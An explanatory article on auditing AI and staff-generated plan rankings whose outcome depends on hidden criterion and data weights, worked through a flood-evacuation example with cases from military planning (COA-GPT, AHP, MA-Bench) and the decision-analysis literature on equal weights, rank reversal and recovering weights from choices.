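# Auditing AI-generated plans when the ranking of options depends on hidden data weights

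## What is a plan recommender, and where do its weights come from?

A plan recommender is a computer system that generates or receives several plans for one problem, such as crossing a river under fire or evacuating a town, and ranks them in order of preference. It might use a spreadsheet, a simulation, or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The plan at the top of the list is the recommendation.

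One plan is seldom better than another in every respect. If one is fast but dangerous and another is slow but safe, someone or something has to decide how much speed counts against safety before the plans can be ranked. Each respect in which people compare plans is a criterion, and the number that sets how much it counts is its criterion weight. When an estimate of a plan's speed combines several sources, each source's share in the result is its data weight.

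The reviewer, the person who must accept or reject the recommendation, often sees none of these numbers. Auditing a ranking means working back from the list to the weights and asking whether those weights are justified. Much of the documented practice is military, because army staffs have long used a fixed procedure to compare rival plans, which they call courses of action. The same problem arises in civilian planning, and a small civilian case is enough to show the arithmetic.

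### From a problem to a ranking

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and the emergency office asks a plan recommender what to do. The office describes the problem: how many people, which roads, how many hours. The system produces three evacuation plans and gives each a score from 0 to 10 for speed, safety and economy, where a high score for economy means a cheap plan. It then multiplies every score by the weight of its criterion, adds up the products and sorts the plans by the sum:

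weighted total = (speed weight × speed score) + (safety weight × safety score) + (economy weight × economy score)

The weights in this example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the office cannot see them.

| Plan | Speed (weight 0.5) | Safety (weight 0.3) | Economy (weight 0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.9 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |

Plan A is the least safe of the three plans, but it ranks first with 6.9 points, of which 4.5 come from speed, 1.2 from safety and 1.2 from economy.

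The weights determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. If speed has a weight of 0.5 and safety has 0.3, one extra point of speed makes up for losing about 1.7 points of safety. An official who agrees that speed matters most might still reject that trade, especially without knowing what a point of safety means in injuries. The scores also need a common scale before they can be added. Converting minutes and money to that scale (normalisation) can change the order of the plans, and under some methods so can adding or removing a plan (rank reversal).

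Plan A's speed score of 9 combines two sources: a traffic model, which gives it a 10, and records of past evacuations, which give it a 5. The system gave the traffic model a data weight of 0.8 and the records 0.2, so the speed score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Speed has a criterion weight of 0.5, so each point from the traffic model adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to A's total, while each point of safety adds 0.3. The decision about how far to trust the traffic model therefore gives it more influence on the total, per point, than the whole safety criterion. An office that saw only the three criterion weights would not know this.

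### The same sum on paper

Staff officers can do this sum by hand. In the US Army's standard planning routine, the military decision-making process, the fifth step is to compare courses of action. The staff guide *ATP 5-0.2-1* includes an example of the usual tool for this, a decision matrix, which is a grid of plans and criteria with a total for each plan.

Marine Corps University's teaching slide *6-16 Rank Comparison* shows the simplest version. The staff ranks the plans on each criterion, adds up the ranks, and favours the plan with the lowest total. Of the flood plans, A ranks first for speed, third for safety and second for economy, for a total of 6. B totals 5 and C totals 7, so the staff favours B.

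The slide's narrator recommends the method as a way to minimise bias and intuition. But leaving out the weights makes every criterion count equally, which is itself a choice of weights. Multiplying each rank by the hidden weight of its criterion changes the totals to 1.8 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.2 for C. A now wins with the lowest total, although the judgements about the plans themselves have not changed.

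Captain Jonathan J. Schropfer writes in *Army Chemical Review* that staffs commonly weight the criteria improperly, which produces incorrect results. The Army's own manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), also contained mistakes on this step. In April 2016 the Army issued a change that, among other things, "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria".

An officer might accidentally reverse the weights by numbering the criteria in order of priority, with 1 for the most important, and then multiplying the ranks by those numbers. The most important criterion then has the least effect on the total. If speed is 1, safety is 2 and economy is 3, plan B beats plan A by 8 to 13 (the lower total wins), even though the officer meant to put speed first.

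A matrix also needs real alternatives to compare. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, retired major Lance Brender (2025) draws on his experience teaching the process to describe staffs who habitually produce one directed plan "with two throwaways". No choice of weights can make such a ranking informative, because the staff chose the winner before scoring the plans. The same worry applies to a machine that generates one serious plan and pads the list with weak ones.

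Still, a reviewer can read the weights on the paper matrix and ask the officer who wrote them to explain them.

### Two machine planners

Military secrecy keeps most automated planners out of public view, but *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the full instructions and test results for the planner it describes. The COA-GPT system, from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a general-purpose language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the text-only tests) a long prompt containing excerpts from military doctrine and a list of permitted commands. A commander adds the mission, the terrain, and the position of every friendly and hostile unit. Within seconds the model returns courses of action, each with a name, a description of the strategy, and an order for every friendly unit. The commander picks one and corrects it in ordinary language, for instance by asking that both aviation units attack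 the enemy's aviation. After approval, software runs the plan several times in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*.

No one states a criterion weight at any point in this process. The prompt requires each plan to be "acceptable", which it defines as balancing cost and risk against the advantage gained, without quantifying that balance. The commander chooses which plan goes forward.

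Numbers appear only at the end, in the game score. A plan earns 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it neutralises. It loses 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each retreat over a bridge already crossed. These points are effectively criterion weights, and they give losing a friendly unit the same weight as neutralising an enemy one.

The results reflect that weighting. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human corrections, the text-only version had a higher average score than every earlier AI method they compared it with, but it also lost more friendly units. They suggest this is because COA-GPT gives each unit one order at the start, whereas the other methods steer their units throughout the battle. That may well be right, but the ranking still depends on the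 weights. A commander who weighed each friendly loss three times as heavily as each enemy loss would need a different score, which might rank another method first.

COA-GPT is still an experiment, but it has now been used outside the video game. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), it was part of a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, to help soldiers generate and compare options. Researchers can now swap its components without rebuilding the whole system. This is useful for research but makes auditing harder, because what a reviewer learns about the weighting in one configuration may not hold in the next.

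*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a more ambitious design from South Korea that would automate the whole planning phase. A language model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract the tasks. Other models would turn maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy. AI would then generate feasible courses of action and play each one against the most likely enemy plan in a simulated wargame. The final stage would compare the results and recommend a course of action.

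This is a blueprint, not a working system. Park and colleagues say the final comparison should consider each plan's probability of success, estimated damage and reliability "comprehensively", but they do not say how much each should count. In a later passage on the architecture, the system selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success and examines its strengths and weaknesses afterwards. Read literally, that gives success a weight of 1 and damage a weight of 0. The two passages describe different recommenders, and a commander looking at the output would have trouble telling which one had produced it. Park and colleagues insist that the system explain how it arrived at each predicted outcome, but a complete explanation of the outcomes could still leave out how the system traded one against another.

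### Four ways in for a weight

In the simplest case, a person sets the criterion weights directly. This may be a commander, a staff officer, someone in the emergency office in the flood case, or a programmer whose default nobody has looked at since. People also chose the tens in COA-GPT's game score, but they did so for a test scenario, so a commander in a real operation would have no reason to feel bound by them.

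A model can also invent the criterion weights. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025) wanted to rank cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where security staff practise against attacks. They had ten criteria but no expert panel to weight them, so they used ChatGPT 5 to simulate a panel with four roles, including a security engineer and an operations manager.

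The weights come from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which a respondent rates how many times more important one criterion is than another, for every pair of criteria, on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers fill a square table M. The weights are the list of numbers **w** that satisfies M**w** = λ**w** for the largest λ, rescaled to add up to 1. Roughly, this finds the single list of weights that best fits all the pairwise answers. The fit can be loose. ChatGPT rated realism nine times as important as cost, but the final weights were 0.317 and 0.016, a ratio of about twenty.

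The method includes a check for contradictions. With ten criteria, perfectly consistent answers would give a λ of 10, and the simulated panel's answers gave 10.92. Kampourakis and colleagues compute (10.92 − 10) / 9 = 0.102 and divide by 1.49, the average for random tables of that size. The resulting ratio, 0.069, is under the customary limit of 0.10. This shows only that the answers roughly agree with each other, so absurd priorities would also pass if they were consistent. The prompt had also told the model to make sure the ratio was below 0.10.

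Kampourakis and colleagues scored two platforms from 1 to 5 on each criterion. With the invented weights, PowerCyber, an electricity-grid testbed with real industrial hardware, beat ENIGMA, a digital replica of a vehicle's internal network, by 3.28 to 2.65. (The printed scores and weights actually give PowerCyber 3.09, which doesn't change the order.) With equal weights, ENIGMA wins by 2.9 to 2.4. So the winner depends on weights that a language model produced in answer to a prompt. Kampourakis and colleagues call the weights illustrative until human experts have confirmed them, and they expect that a different mix of simulated roles would have changed them.

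Data weights enter at a lower level, wherever a system combines sources. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the flood example are unusual only because they are written out. In the design by Park and colleagues, the map of enemy positions uses solid lines for units that sensors have observed and dashed lines for units that a model infers from enemy doctrine and terrain. This helps the reader, but it doesn't show how heavily an inferred unit counts once the wargame starts.

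Some data weights are zero by accident. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture* (Pfaff and Hickey, 2025) lists collecting data across different formats and security classifications as one of the obstacles to AI planning. A report that never reaches the system because it is in the wrong format has no effect on the ranking, though probably nobody decided to exclude it.

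Finally, a model can absorb weights in training. Park and colleagues suggest training the wargame model on courses of action that count as optimal according to tactical discussions, doctrine and historical combat data. Whoever picks those examples trades off speed against losses, or surprise against supply. The trained model would tend to reproduce those trade-offs, but it would contain no number labelled "losses" for a reviewer to look up. If most of the examples come from one kind of terrain or reflect one army's habits, that terrain or those habits will also have most of the influence on the result.

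A language model that ranks plans directly is the extreme case, because it may have no explicit weights at all. When asked which of the three flood plans is best, it can return an order without ever computing a total. If it consistently puts the faster plan first until the gap in safety becomes large, it is behaving *as if* it gave speed a certain weight, and a reviewer can reasonably talk about that weight. But the pattern might shift with the wording of the request or the order in which the plans appear, which wouldn't happen with a fixed set of weights. A model may also write out weights when asked, but they may not be the ones that fit its choices.

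### What an audit has to establish

The audit checks whether the preference for plan A is based on sound evidence or on an arbitrary choice of weights. Auditors need to treat criterion weights and data weights differently.

A criterion weight expresses a value judgement. Measurement can't establish that speed should have a weight of 0.5, because reasonable people can disagree about how much danger to accept for an earlier finish. Such a weight needs an owner who has the authority to make that trade-off, knows the number and is prepared to answer for it. In the flood case, the owner might be the head of the emergency office, but could hardly be the software supplier.

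A data weight is a claim about reliability, which needs supporting evidence and can be checked. Giving the traffic model a weight of 0.8 implies that it predicts evacuation times much better than the records do. Someone can compare the model's past predictions with what happened on the roads, and find out whether it was ever tested on a town with flooded streets.

A weight is arbitrary when nobody has taken responsibility for it and no evidence supports it. Calling a weight arbitrary is a narrower criticism than calling it wrong. If an emergency chief insists on 0.8 for the traffic model because of a hunch, the weight is no longer arbitrary, because the chief has taken responsibility for it. But it is still unsupported, and the chief's authority does not make the model more accurate. A well-supported data weight can still be wrong if the next flood is unlike the previous ones.

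The two kinds of weight overlap. Suppose that underestimating the evacuation time could leave people on a flooded road, while overestimating it only costs money. A cautious office might then give records of longer evacuations more weight than their accuracy justifies. Part of that data weight would be a value judgement, and someone would need to be responsible for it, as for any other value judgement.

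### Why the outcome cannot settle it

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) explains why carrying out plan A and seeing whether it succeeds does not work as a way to judge the recommender. Pfaff, a philosopher and retired colonel at the US Army War College, starts from the usual basis for trusting a machine, which is its record. A record is a fair guide for a system that recognises tanks in photographs, because a person can look at the photograph and check. But a plan concerns the future, so there is nothing to check it against beforehand.

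Judging a plan after it has been carried out is not much easier. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data with no real connection to the matter at hand. Pfaff gives the example of a well-known image classifier that correctly separated huskies from wolves, but did so by the snow in the background. Such cases are hard to catch because users generally do not know which data a system considered or how it weighed them.

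The same difficulty arises with human commanders. In the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant went against the accepted principles of the time by leaving the Union army's supply lines behind, and he went on to take Vicksburg. Pfaff allows that this may have been a politically motivated gamble rather than a brilliant judgement, and the victory is consistent with either explanation.

In the flooded town, everybody might get out safely under plan A because the rain stopped three hours early. Or a bridge on plan A's route might fail and kill people, even though plan B would have sent them over a worse bridge. Only one plan can be used that night, so nobody can compare the two outcomes.

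I think it matters how far this argument reaches, because it is stronger against a single outcome than against a long series of them.

A recommender that handled hundreds of similar evacuations would build up a useful record, even if each case remained debatable. Town-wide floods and military campaigns are too rare and too different from each other to provide such a record. However, parts of a plan are easier to test than the whole. Anyone with the road data can check whether the traffic model's predicted hours were close to the real ones, even though nobody can verify that plan A was the best.

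Pfaff proposes using three groups of measures to assess how well the whole arrangement of people, data and machines fits its surroundings. Representational fit covers whether the picture of the situation is accurate, intelligible and clear about uncertainty. Inference fit covers the reasoning, including whether an explanation accounts for the evidence, agrees with what people already know and gives a commander enough to act on. Output and adaptability fit covers the quality of the resulting decisions and how well the system revises itself and reconsiders alternatives after feedback. Staffs would score these measures in every planning cycle and track the trend. In a shorter commentary, *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff describes the aim as knowing whether a system is good enough for a specific mission, place and time.

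This only indirectly helps a reviewer who has a single ranking to check, because a system could score well for fit overall and still rank the wrong plan first in that case. The measures also have their own weights. To judge plausibility, Pfaff has analysts identify the relevant variables and weight them differently where appropriate. The measure of whether a hypothesis justifies action combines the other inference scores and compares the result with a threshold that depends on how much risk the commander will take. Pfaff acknowledges that this last step may be subjective, and the monograph gives no numbers for it, so a staff that adopted the scheme would have to choose and justify them.

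## When do the weights decide the ranking, and when do they hardly matter?

### Plans that win or lose under any weights

A reviewer who cannot see the weights should first find out whether they could change the order. Sometimes the scores alone show this. If one plan scores at least as high as another on every criterion, and higher on at least one, it dominates the other, and no set of non-negative weights can put the weaker plan ahead. A plan that dominates all its rivals comes first however speed and safety are weighted, though that means little if the rivals are throwaways of the kind Brender describes.

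None of the three flood plans dominates another. C (6 for speed, 6 for safety and 5 for economy) is safer than A (9, 4 and 6) and faster than B (5, 8 and 7).

But C can never come first, whatever the weights. A plan halfway between A and B would score 7, 6 and 6.5, which is at least as good as C on every criterion, so its total would be at least as high as C's. Its total would also be the average of A's and B's totals, so either A or B must score at least as high as the halfway plan, and therefore at least as high as C. C can't even tie for first place, because it would have to match the halfway plan's total. That happens only if safety gets all the weight, and then B beats C by 8 to 6. The hidden weights therefore affect only whether A or B comes first.

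This assumes that the scores are right. If the office trusted only the records of past evacuations, in which A scored 5 for speed, B would match A on speed and beat it on both other criteria. B would then dominate A, so the ranking would depend on the data weight, even though it had appeared to depend on the criterion weights.

### The dispute over equal weights

Counting every criterion equally is appealing when people can't agree on the weights or can't see them. Research on forecasting in the 1970s strongly supported this idea.

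Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, looked at forecasts that add up several weighted predictors, and asked how much accuracy a forecaster loses by giving every predictor the same weight. Suppose the predictors share a common scale and are uncorrelated, and their best weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The forecaster uses 0.5 for all of them. The loss, measured as a share of the variation the forecast should explain, is the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Wainer put the average loss at 1/96 per predictor, or about 3% with three predictors. (The average squared error over that range is actually 1/48, so the figure should be about 6%, which is still small.)

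*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects results from real forecasts. In one study, students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Adding up the ten measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Weights fitted to part of the data gave 0.57 on the rest, slightly lower because fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Fitted weights did better in a study of 861 psychiatric patients, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights.

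Wainer's argument has two conditions. A higher value must be better on every predictor, and the predictors should correlate positively with each other. If students with high test scores also tend to have good grades, almost any weights will favour the same students.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, replied that the second condition almost never holds when someone has to choose between options. Take two criteria on a common scale with weights w and 1 − w, and let r be their correlation across the options. It follows from McClelland's result that equal weights reproduce this share of the variation in the true totals:

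share = (1 + r) / (2 × [1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)])

Suppose the true weights on two criteria are 0.75 and 0.25. If the criteria are uncorrelated, equal weights reproduce 80% of the variation in the true scores. If their correlation is −0.93, which McClelland found for a moderate trade-off between the criteria, equal weights reproduce only about an eighth of it.

Strong negative correlations between criteria are normal on a shortlist because people drop any plan that is slower, more dangerous and more expensive than another. Each remaining plan must then be better than every other in some respect and worse in some other. Among the three flood plans, speed and safety have a correlation of −0.96.

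Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, demonstrated this with eight imaginary cars, which they gave random scores on four attributes. At first all the attributes correlated positively, but after they removed the four dominated cars, the second and third attributes had a correlation of −0.89. A buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 should choose car 3, which beats car 2 by 78.7 to 65.1. Equal weights would lead the buyer to choose car 2 instead, by 77.25 to 66.25, even though the two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.90, which would be excellent in a forecasting study.

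Each side was right about its own problem. Forecasters want to be roughly right about everyone in a large group, while planners have to pick one of a few options that already conflict. A reviewer of plans is nearly always in McClelland's situation.

Both sides also discussed the Denver police's search for a new handgun bullet in 1974. The city argued about how much weight to give a bullet's power to stop an attacker relative to the injuries it would cause. According to Dawes, Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts score the candidates, gave the criteria equal weights, and found a bullet that everyone accepted. Dawes treats this as a success for equal weights.

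McClelland reexamined the 80 candidate bullets and found that only three could rank first, whatever the weights. Dawes counts eight bullets that no other bullet dominates, so five of them seem to be in plan C's position. The least harmful bullet ranks first if the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, the most powerful one if it is above 0.54, and a compromise if it is in between. With equal weights, the compromise ranks first. If the city's true weight on stopping power were 0.7, choosing the compromise would give it only 65% of the value it could have had.

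The accepted bullet was also better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure than the old one, so both sides could prefer it without agreeing on weights. This probably explains the settlement better than equal weighting does.

McClelland conceded that weights needn't be precise. Getting their order of importance right usually avoids most of the loss. In one worked example with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights lose 10% of the possible value, while swapping the two weights loses 40%. An officer who uses priority numbers as weights makes that swap. Stillwell and Edwards report a simulation by David Seaver that supports McClelland's point. Among 100 undominated options, totals from weights in the right order but with the wrong sizes correlated 0.96 with the true totals, compared with 0.51 for equal weights.

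Ranking the criteria correctly by importance still doesn't guarantee the right plan. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, speed remains the most important criterion in the flood case and economy the least, but B beats A by 6.55 to 6.50. On those weights the office loses only 0.05 points by choosing A, even though the two plans differ by four points in safety.

Weights can still be nearly irrelevant where the conditions of the forecasting studies hold. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), twenty language models wrote mission analyses, the briefs in which a military staff sets out a problem before anyone proposes a plan. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass/fail items written by experts. Critically important items have a weight of 9 and slightly important ones have 2, but counting the items each model got right produces almost the same ranking, with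 a rank correlation of 0.99. This is presumably because a model that does well on one kind of item tends to do well on the others. Some neighbouring models do change places, which would matter to a buyer choosing between them.

### A weight means nothing without its scale

The flood weights multiply scores from 0 to 10. Many ranking methods rescale the scores first, so that on each criterion the worst plan on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1:

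rescaled score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

With the same weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plan A still wins with a score of 0.60, against 0.50 for B and 0.28 for C. Suppose someone adds a very weak plan D, which scores 1 for speed, 5 for safety and 5 for economy.

| Plan | Speed, rescaled without D | Speed, rescaled with D | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
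| A | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| D | – | 0 | – | 0.08 |

B takes the lead, although no weight has changed and D could never win. Before D was added, the speed scores ran from 5 to 9, so each original point of speed added 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 to a total. With D they run from 1 to 9, so each point adds only 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. A point of safety adds 0.075 in both cases. One point of speed therefore makes up for about 0.8 points of safety, down from about 1.7. A reviewer who obtained the weights would see 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 both times.

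This is an example of rank reversal. The best-known case involves the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the method of pairwise comparisons that Kampourakis and colleagues used to get weights from ChatGPT. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of an existing option can reverse the order of the others. In its original form, the method divides the scores on each criterion by their sum, so each new option lowers the scores of the rest.

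Adding copies of a plan can change the ranking of the flood plans too. If each criterion's scores are divided by their sum, A beats B by 0.358 to 0.336. With three more copies of A on the list, B beats A and each copy by 0.172 to 0.169. The copies add far more to the sum of the speed scores than to the sum of the safety scores, so they mostly shrink A's own advantage. A language model could therefore push the top-ranked plan out of first place by generating several slight variations on it.

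Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) defend the method in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*. They argue that when people measure options against each other instead of on an independent scale, the ranks can change as options are added or removed. They also point to the method's ideal mode, which divides by the best score instead of the sum. In that mode, neither D nor the copies of A would change the order, because none of them sets a new best score. The defence is reasonable where an option's value depends on what else is available, as with a fashionable coat that everyone else is wearing. But it is hard to see why adding a bad evacuation plan that nobody will use should make plan B better than plan A.

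*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) traces the problem to treating normalisation and weighting as separate steps, and proposes linking them. Swing weights link them by asking about a specific improvement instead of about importance in general. The head of the emergency office would imagine a plan with the worst listed score on every criterion (5 for speed, 4 for safety and 5 for economy), then choose the one criterion where moving from the worst score to the best would help most. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the official rates the others against it. The flood weights correspond to 100 for speed, 60 for safety and 40 for economy.

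Adding D widens the swing in speed from four points to eight. If every point of speed is equally valuable, the swing is now worth 200, and the weights become 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. A leads B again, by 0.73 to 0.67. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states the general rule that, in a weighted sum, each weight has to be proportional to the value of a one-unit change on its scale. Saying that speed matters more than safety therefore doesn't specify a weight until someone says how much of each is being compared.

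An office can also fix the ends of every scale before it sees any plans, for instance by giving 0 to an evacuation that takes 24 hours and 10 to one that takes four. Adding a new plan then doesn't change the totals of the existing ones. But someone still has to choose the two ends, and moving them has the same effect as changing that criterion's weight.

### Why stated weight and actual influence differ

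If all the plans score the same on a criterion, that criterion has no effect on their order, even with a weight of 0.9. More generally, a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how much the plans' scores on it vary.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure this for indexes such as university league tables. They ask how much of the variation in the totals would disappear, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. When the criteria are uncorrelated, the answer in *Ratings and rankings* reduces to:

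share for criterion i = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₖ²σₖ²)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and σᵢ² is the variance of its scores, or how widely they spread. Squaring the weights increases the ratio between them. If two uncorrelated criteria have equal variances and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3, they explain 74% and 26% of the variation, a ratio of nearly three to one.

Paruolo and colleagues describe a university dean who wants research, teaching and administration to count equally, so gives each a weight of one third. If the research scores have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1, research explains 7/9 of the variation, or 78%. (The article gives 1.6% for each of the others, but the formula gives 11%, which brings the total to 100%.) A lecturer could improve a lot at teaching and hardly move in the ranking.

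Giving all the criteria the same variance doesn't solve the problem if some of them are correlated. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and research is unrelated to either. Research then has a share of 23%, while teaching and administration have 66% each, because the dean has effectively counted one quality twice. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

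The criteria for the Denver bullets had a similar overlap. Dawes says that the three criteria were stopping power, serious injury to the person shot and harm to bystanders, and that the last two were almost perfectly correlated. If each criterion got a third of the weight, the two harm criteria together would get two thirds. Stopping power would get 0.33, which is right at the point where McClelland's winner changes.

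Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indexes, including the United Nations' Human Development Index, and often found large gaps between a criterion's stated importance and its measured influence. In most cases, correlations among the criteria meant that no set of positive weights could produce the stated importance. For the same reason, if an emergency chief asks for speed to have half the influence on a ranking, there may be no way to achieve that with a weighted sum.

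It can be reasonable to leave the gap alone. JRC's *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats a weight in an average as a rate of exchange, which sets how far an advantage on one indicator can offset a disadvantage on another. On that reading, the dean's weights are correct if one point of research is worth one point of teaching, and research dominates only because the staff differ more in research than in teaching. It would still be a mistake to present the weights as measures of importance.

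Variance is also a crude measure for a list of three plans. To see what put A ahead of B, a reviewer can multiply the difference between their scores on each criterion by that criterion's weight. On the original scale, only speed favors A, giving it an advantage of 2.0. Safety reduces that by 1.2 and economy by 0.2, which leaves the lead of 0.6. Economy has a weight of 0.2 but barely affects this comparison, because the two plans' economy scores differ by only one point.

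### What a weighted sum hides

A criterion missing from the list has a weight of zero. Adjusting the listed weights won't reveal the omission, because every version of the ranking leaves out that criterion.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) uses the Vietnam War as a warning for AI planners. Capturing territory meant little in that war, so the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. Better reporting might have fixed the inflated data, but even accurate counts would have left out an important criterion, which was how determined the Viet Cong were to go on fighting.

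In the flood case, the missing criterion might be how well each plan serves people who don't have a car. Suppose A scores 3 on this and B scores 8. If the office gave this criterion a weight of just 0.11 and shrank the other weights in proportion, B would win.

Including a criterion in a weighted sum may not be enough to protect people, because high scores on other criteria can offset a low score on that one. *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Ambtman, 2025) ranks military plans on simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality. Proportionality concerns whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm to civilians. The model multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so a plan can make up for poor proportionality by being stealthy and surprising. In the wider planning process, staffs are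 supposed to remove unacceptable plans before they compare the rest. This may catch the worst cases, but the final sum would not exclude any that staffs missed.

Unlike a weighted sum, a veto rejects any plan that falls below a minimum on some criterion, however well the plan does elsewhere. If the emergency office requires at least 5 for safety, plan A is rejected and B wins. If it requires at least 6 for both speed and safety, only plan C survives, although C could never win a weighted sum. Someone who prefers C may be unwilling to trade below a certain level, rather than confused.

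In MA-Bench, the heaviest penalty is meant to work as a veto, but points earned elsewhere can offset it. The benchmark awards points for some items and deducts them for wrong moves, such as presenting an uncertain intelligence assessment as a confirmed fact. The worst kind of error has a weight of −9, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues define it as "a wrong move partial credit must not offset". But a brief's score is the points it earns minus its penalties, divided by the most points it could earn. In their example, a brief that satisfies three items worth 9, 5 and 2 points and makes one of these critical errors scores (16 − 9) / 16 = 0.44. A brief that avoids the error but satisfies only the 5-point item scores 0.31 and ranks lower.

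Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues seem aware of the limitation, because they also publish the number of critical errors separately. A real veto would probably have rejected most of the briefs and left little to rank, since they contained about two critical errors each on average. It would also have depended on the judgements that are hardest to make reliably. The grading model agreed with the majority of four human planners only 64% of the time on critical errors, compared with 78% over all items. Under a veto, one mistaken judgement would remove a brief altogether instead of just lowering its score.

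## Can hidden criterion weights be recovered from the system's choices?

A reviewer can estimate a plan recommender's criterion weights without seeing any code if the recommender will rank plans that the reviewer has written. Psychologists have long done this with people, under the name policy capturing, a term that the Brunswik Society (2022) traces to work at Lackland Air Force Base in the early 1960s. The researcher shows someone many cases, records their judgements and works out which weights would best reproduce them. Conjoint analysis, which dates from the 1970s, applies the same idea to products. In the version that *ConjointNet* (2025) describes, consumers choose between options, and the analyst treats an option's value as the sum of its attributes' values.

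### Working back from choices to weights

The reviewer writes pairs of plans whose scores differ in known ways, records which plan the system ranks higher in each pair, and looks for the weights that best account for the answers. The usual tool is a logistic choice model, in which the probability of preferring a plan rises with its lead in weighted score:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−kD))

D = (speed weight × speed difference) + (safety weight × safety difference) + (economy weight × economy difference)

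P is the probability that the system ranks the first plan above the second. Each difference is the first plan's score minus the second plan's, so D is the gap between their weighted totals. The number e is about 2.718, and k measures how closely the system's rankings follow the totals. When D is 0, P is 0.5 for any k. Plan A's weighted total is 0.6 higher than plan B's. The system would therefore rank A first in about 75% of runs if k were 1.8, and in nearly all runs if k were 10.

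Software then searches for the weights and the value of k that make the recorded answers most probable. Doubling k has the same effect as doubling every weight, so the reviewer must fix the sum of the weights, here at 1.

For the flood system, a reviewer could find the weights by hand by looking for ties. Suppose plan X scores 8 for speed and 3 for safety, plan Y scores 5 for speed, and both score 6 for economy. The reviewer raises Y's safety score one point at a time. At 7 the system still prefers X, at 9 it prefers Y, and at 8 it picks each about half the time. So 3 points of speed are worth 5 points of safety, and the safety weight must be 3/5 = 0.6 times the speed weight. A second series of tests finds a tie between 2 points of speed and 5 of economy, which makes the economy weight 0.4 times the speed weight. The weights add up to 1, so:

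speed weight × (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1

The speed weight is therefore 0.5, which makes safety 0.3 and economy 0.2.

Even without finding a tie, the reviewer can tell from the answers at 7 and 9 that the safety weight is between 0.5 and 0.75 times the speed weight. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses this kind of elimination. It starts with every set of weights that gives each criterion at least 0.01, then discards the sets that contradict an evaluator's earlier choices. In 4,847 later comparisons by 80 evaluators, this settled 110 cases that dominance alone had left open. But the number of errors rose from 23 in 3,269 decisions to 39 in 3,375, so roughly one in seven of the extra decisions did not match the evaluator's choice.

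Fitted weights are easier to judge in everyday units. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms and converted the results into Hong Kong dollars, such as the extra price a model would accept for a harbour view. Gemini 3.1 Pro's values were about twice the human values, and Llama 70B's were about four times the human values. An emergency chief may have no opinion on whether 0.3 is a good weight for safety, but could say whether saving 20 minutes justifies one more expected injury.

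### How many comparisons it takes

With three criteria and a perfectly consistent system, a dozen or so well-chosen pairs would be enough to estimate the weights fairly precisely. If the system's choices are noisy, the reviewer needs more runs. For example, if k is 1.8 and the reviewer runs the test of 3 points of speed against 5 of safety 100 times, the observed split has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With the speed weight held at 0.5, the estimated safety weight is 0.3, give or take 0.04. With only 25 runs, both margins double.

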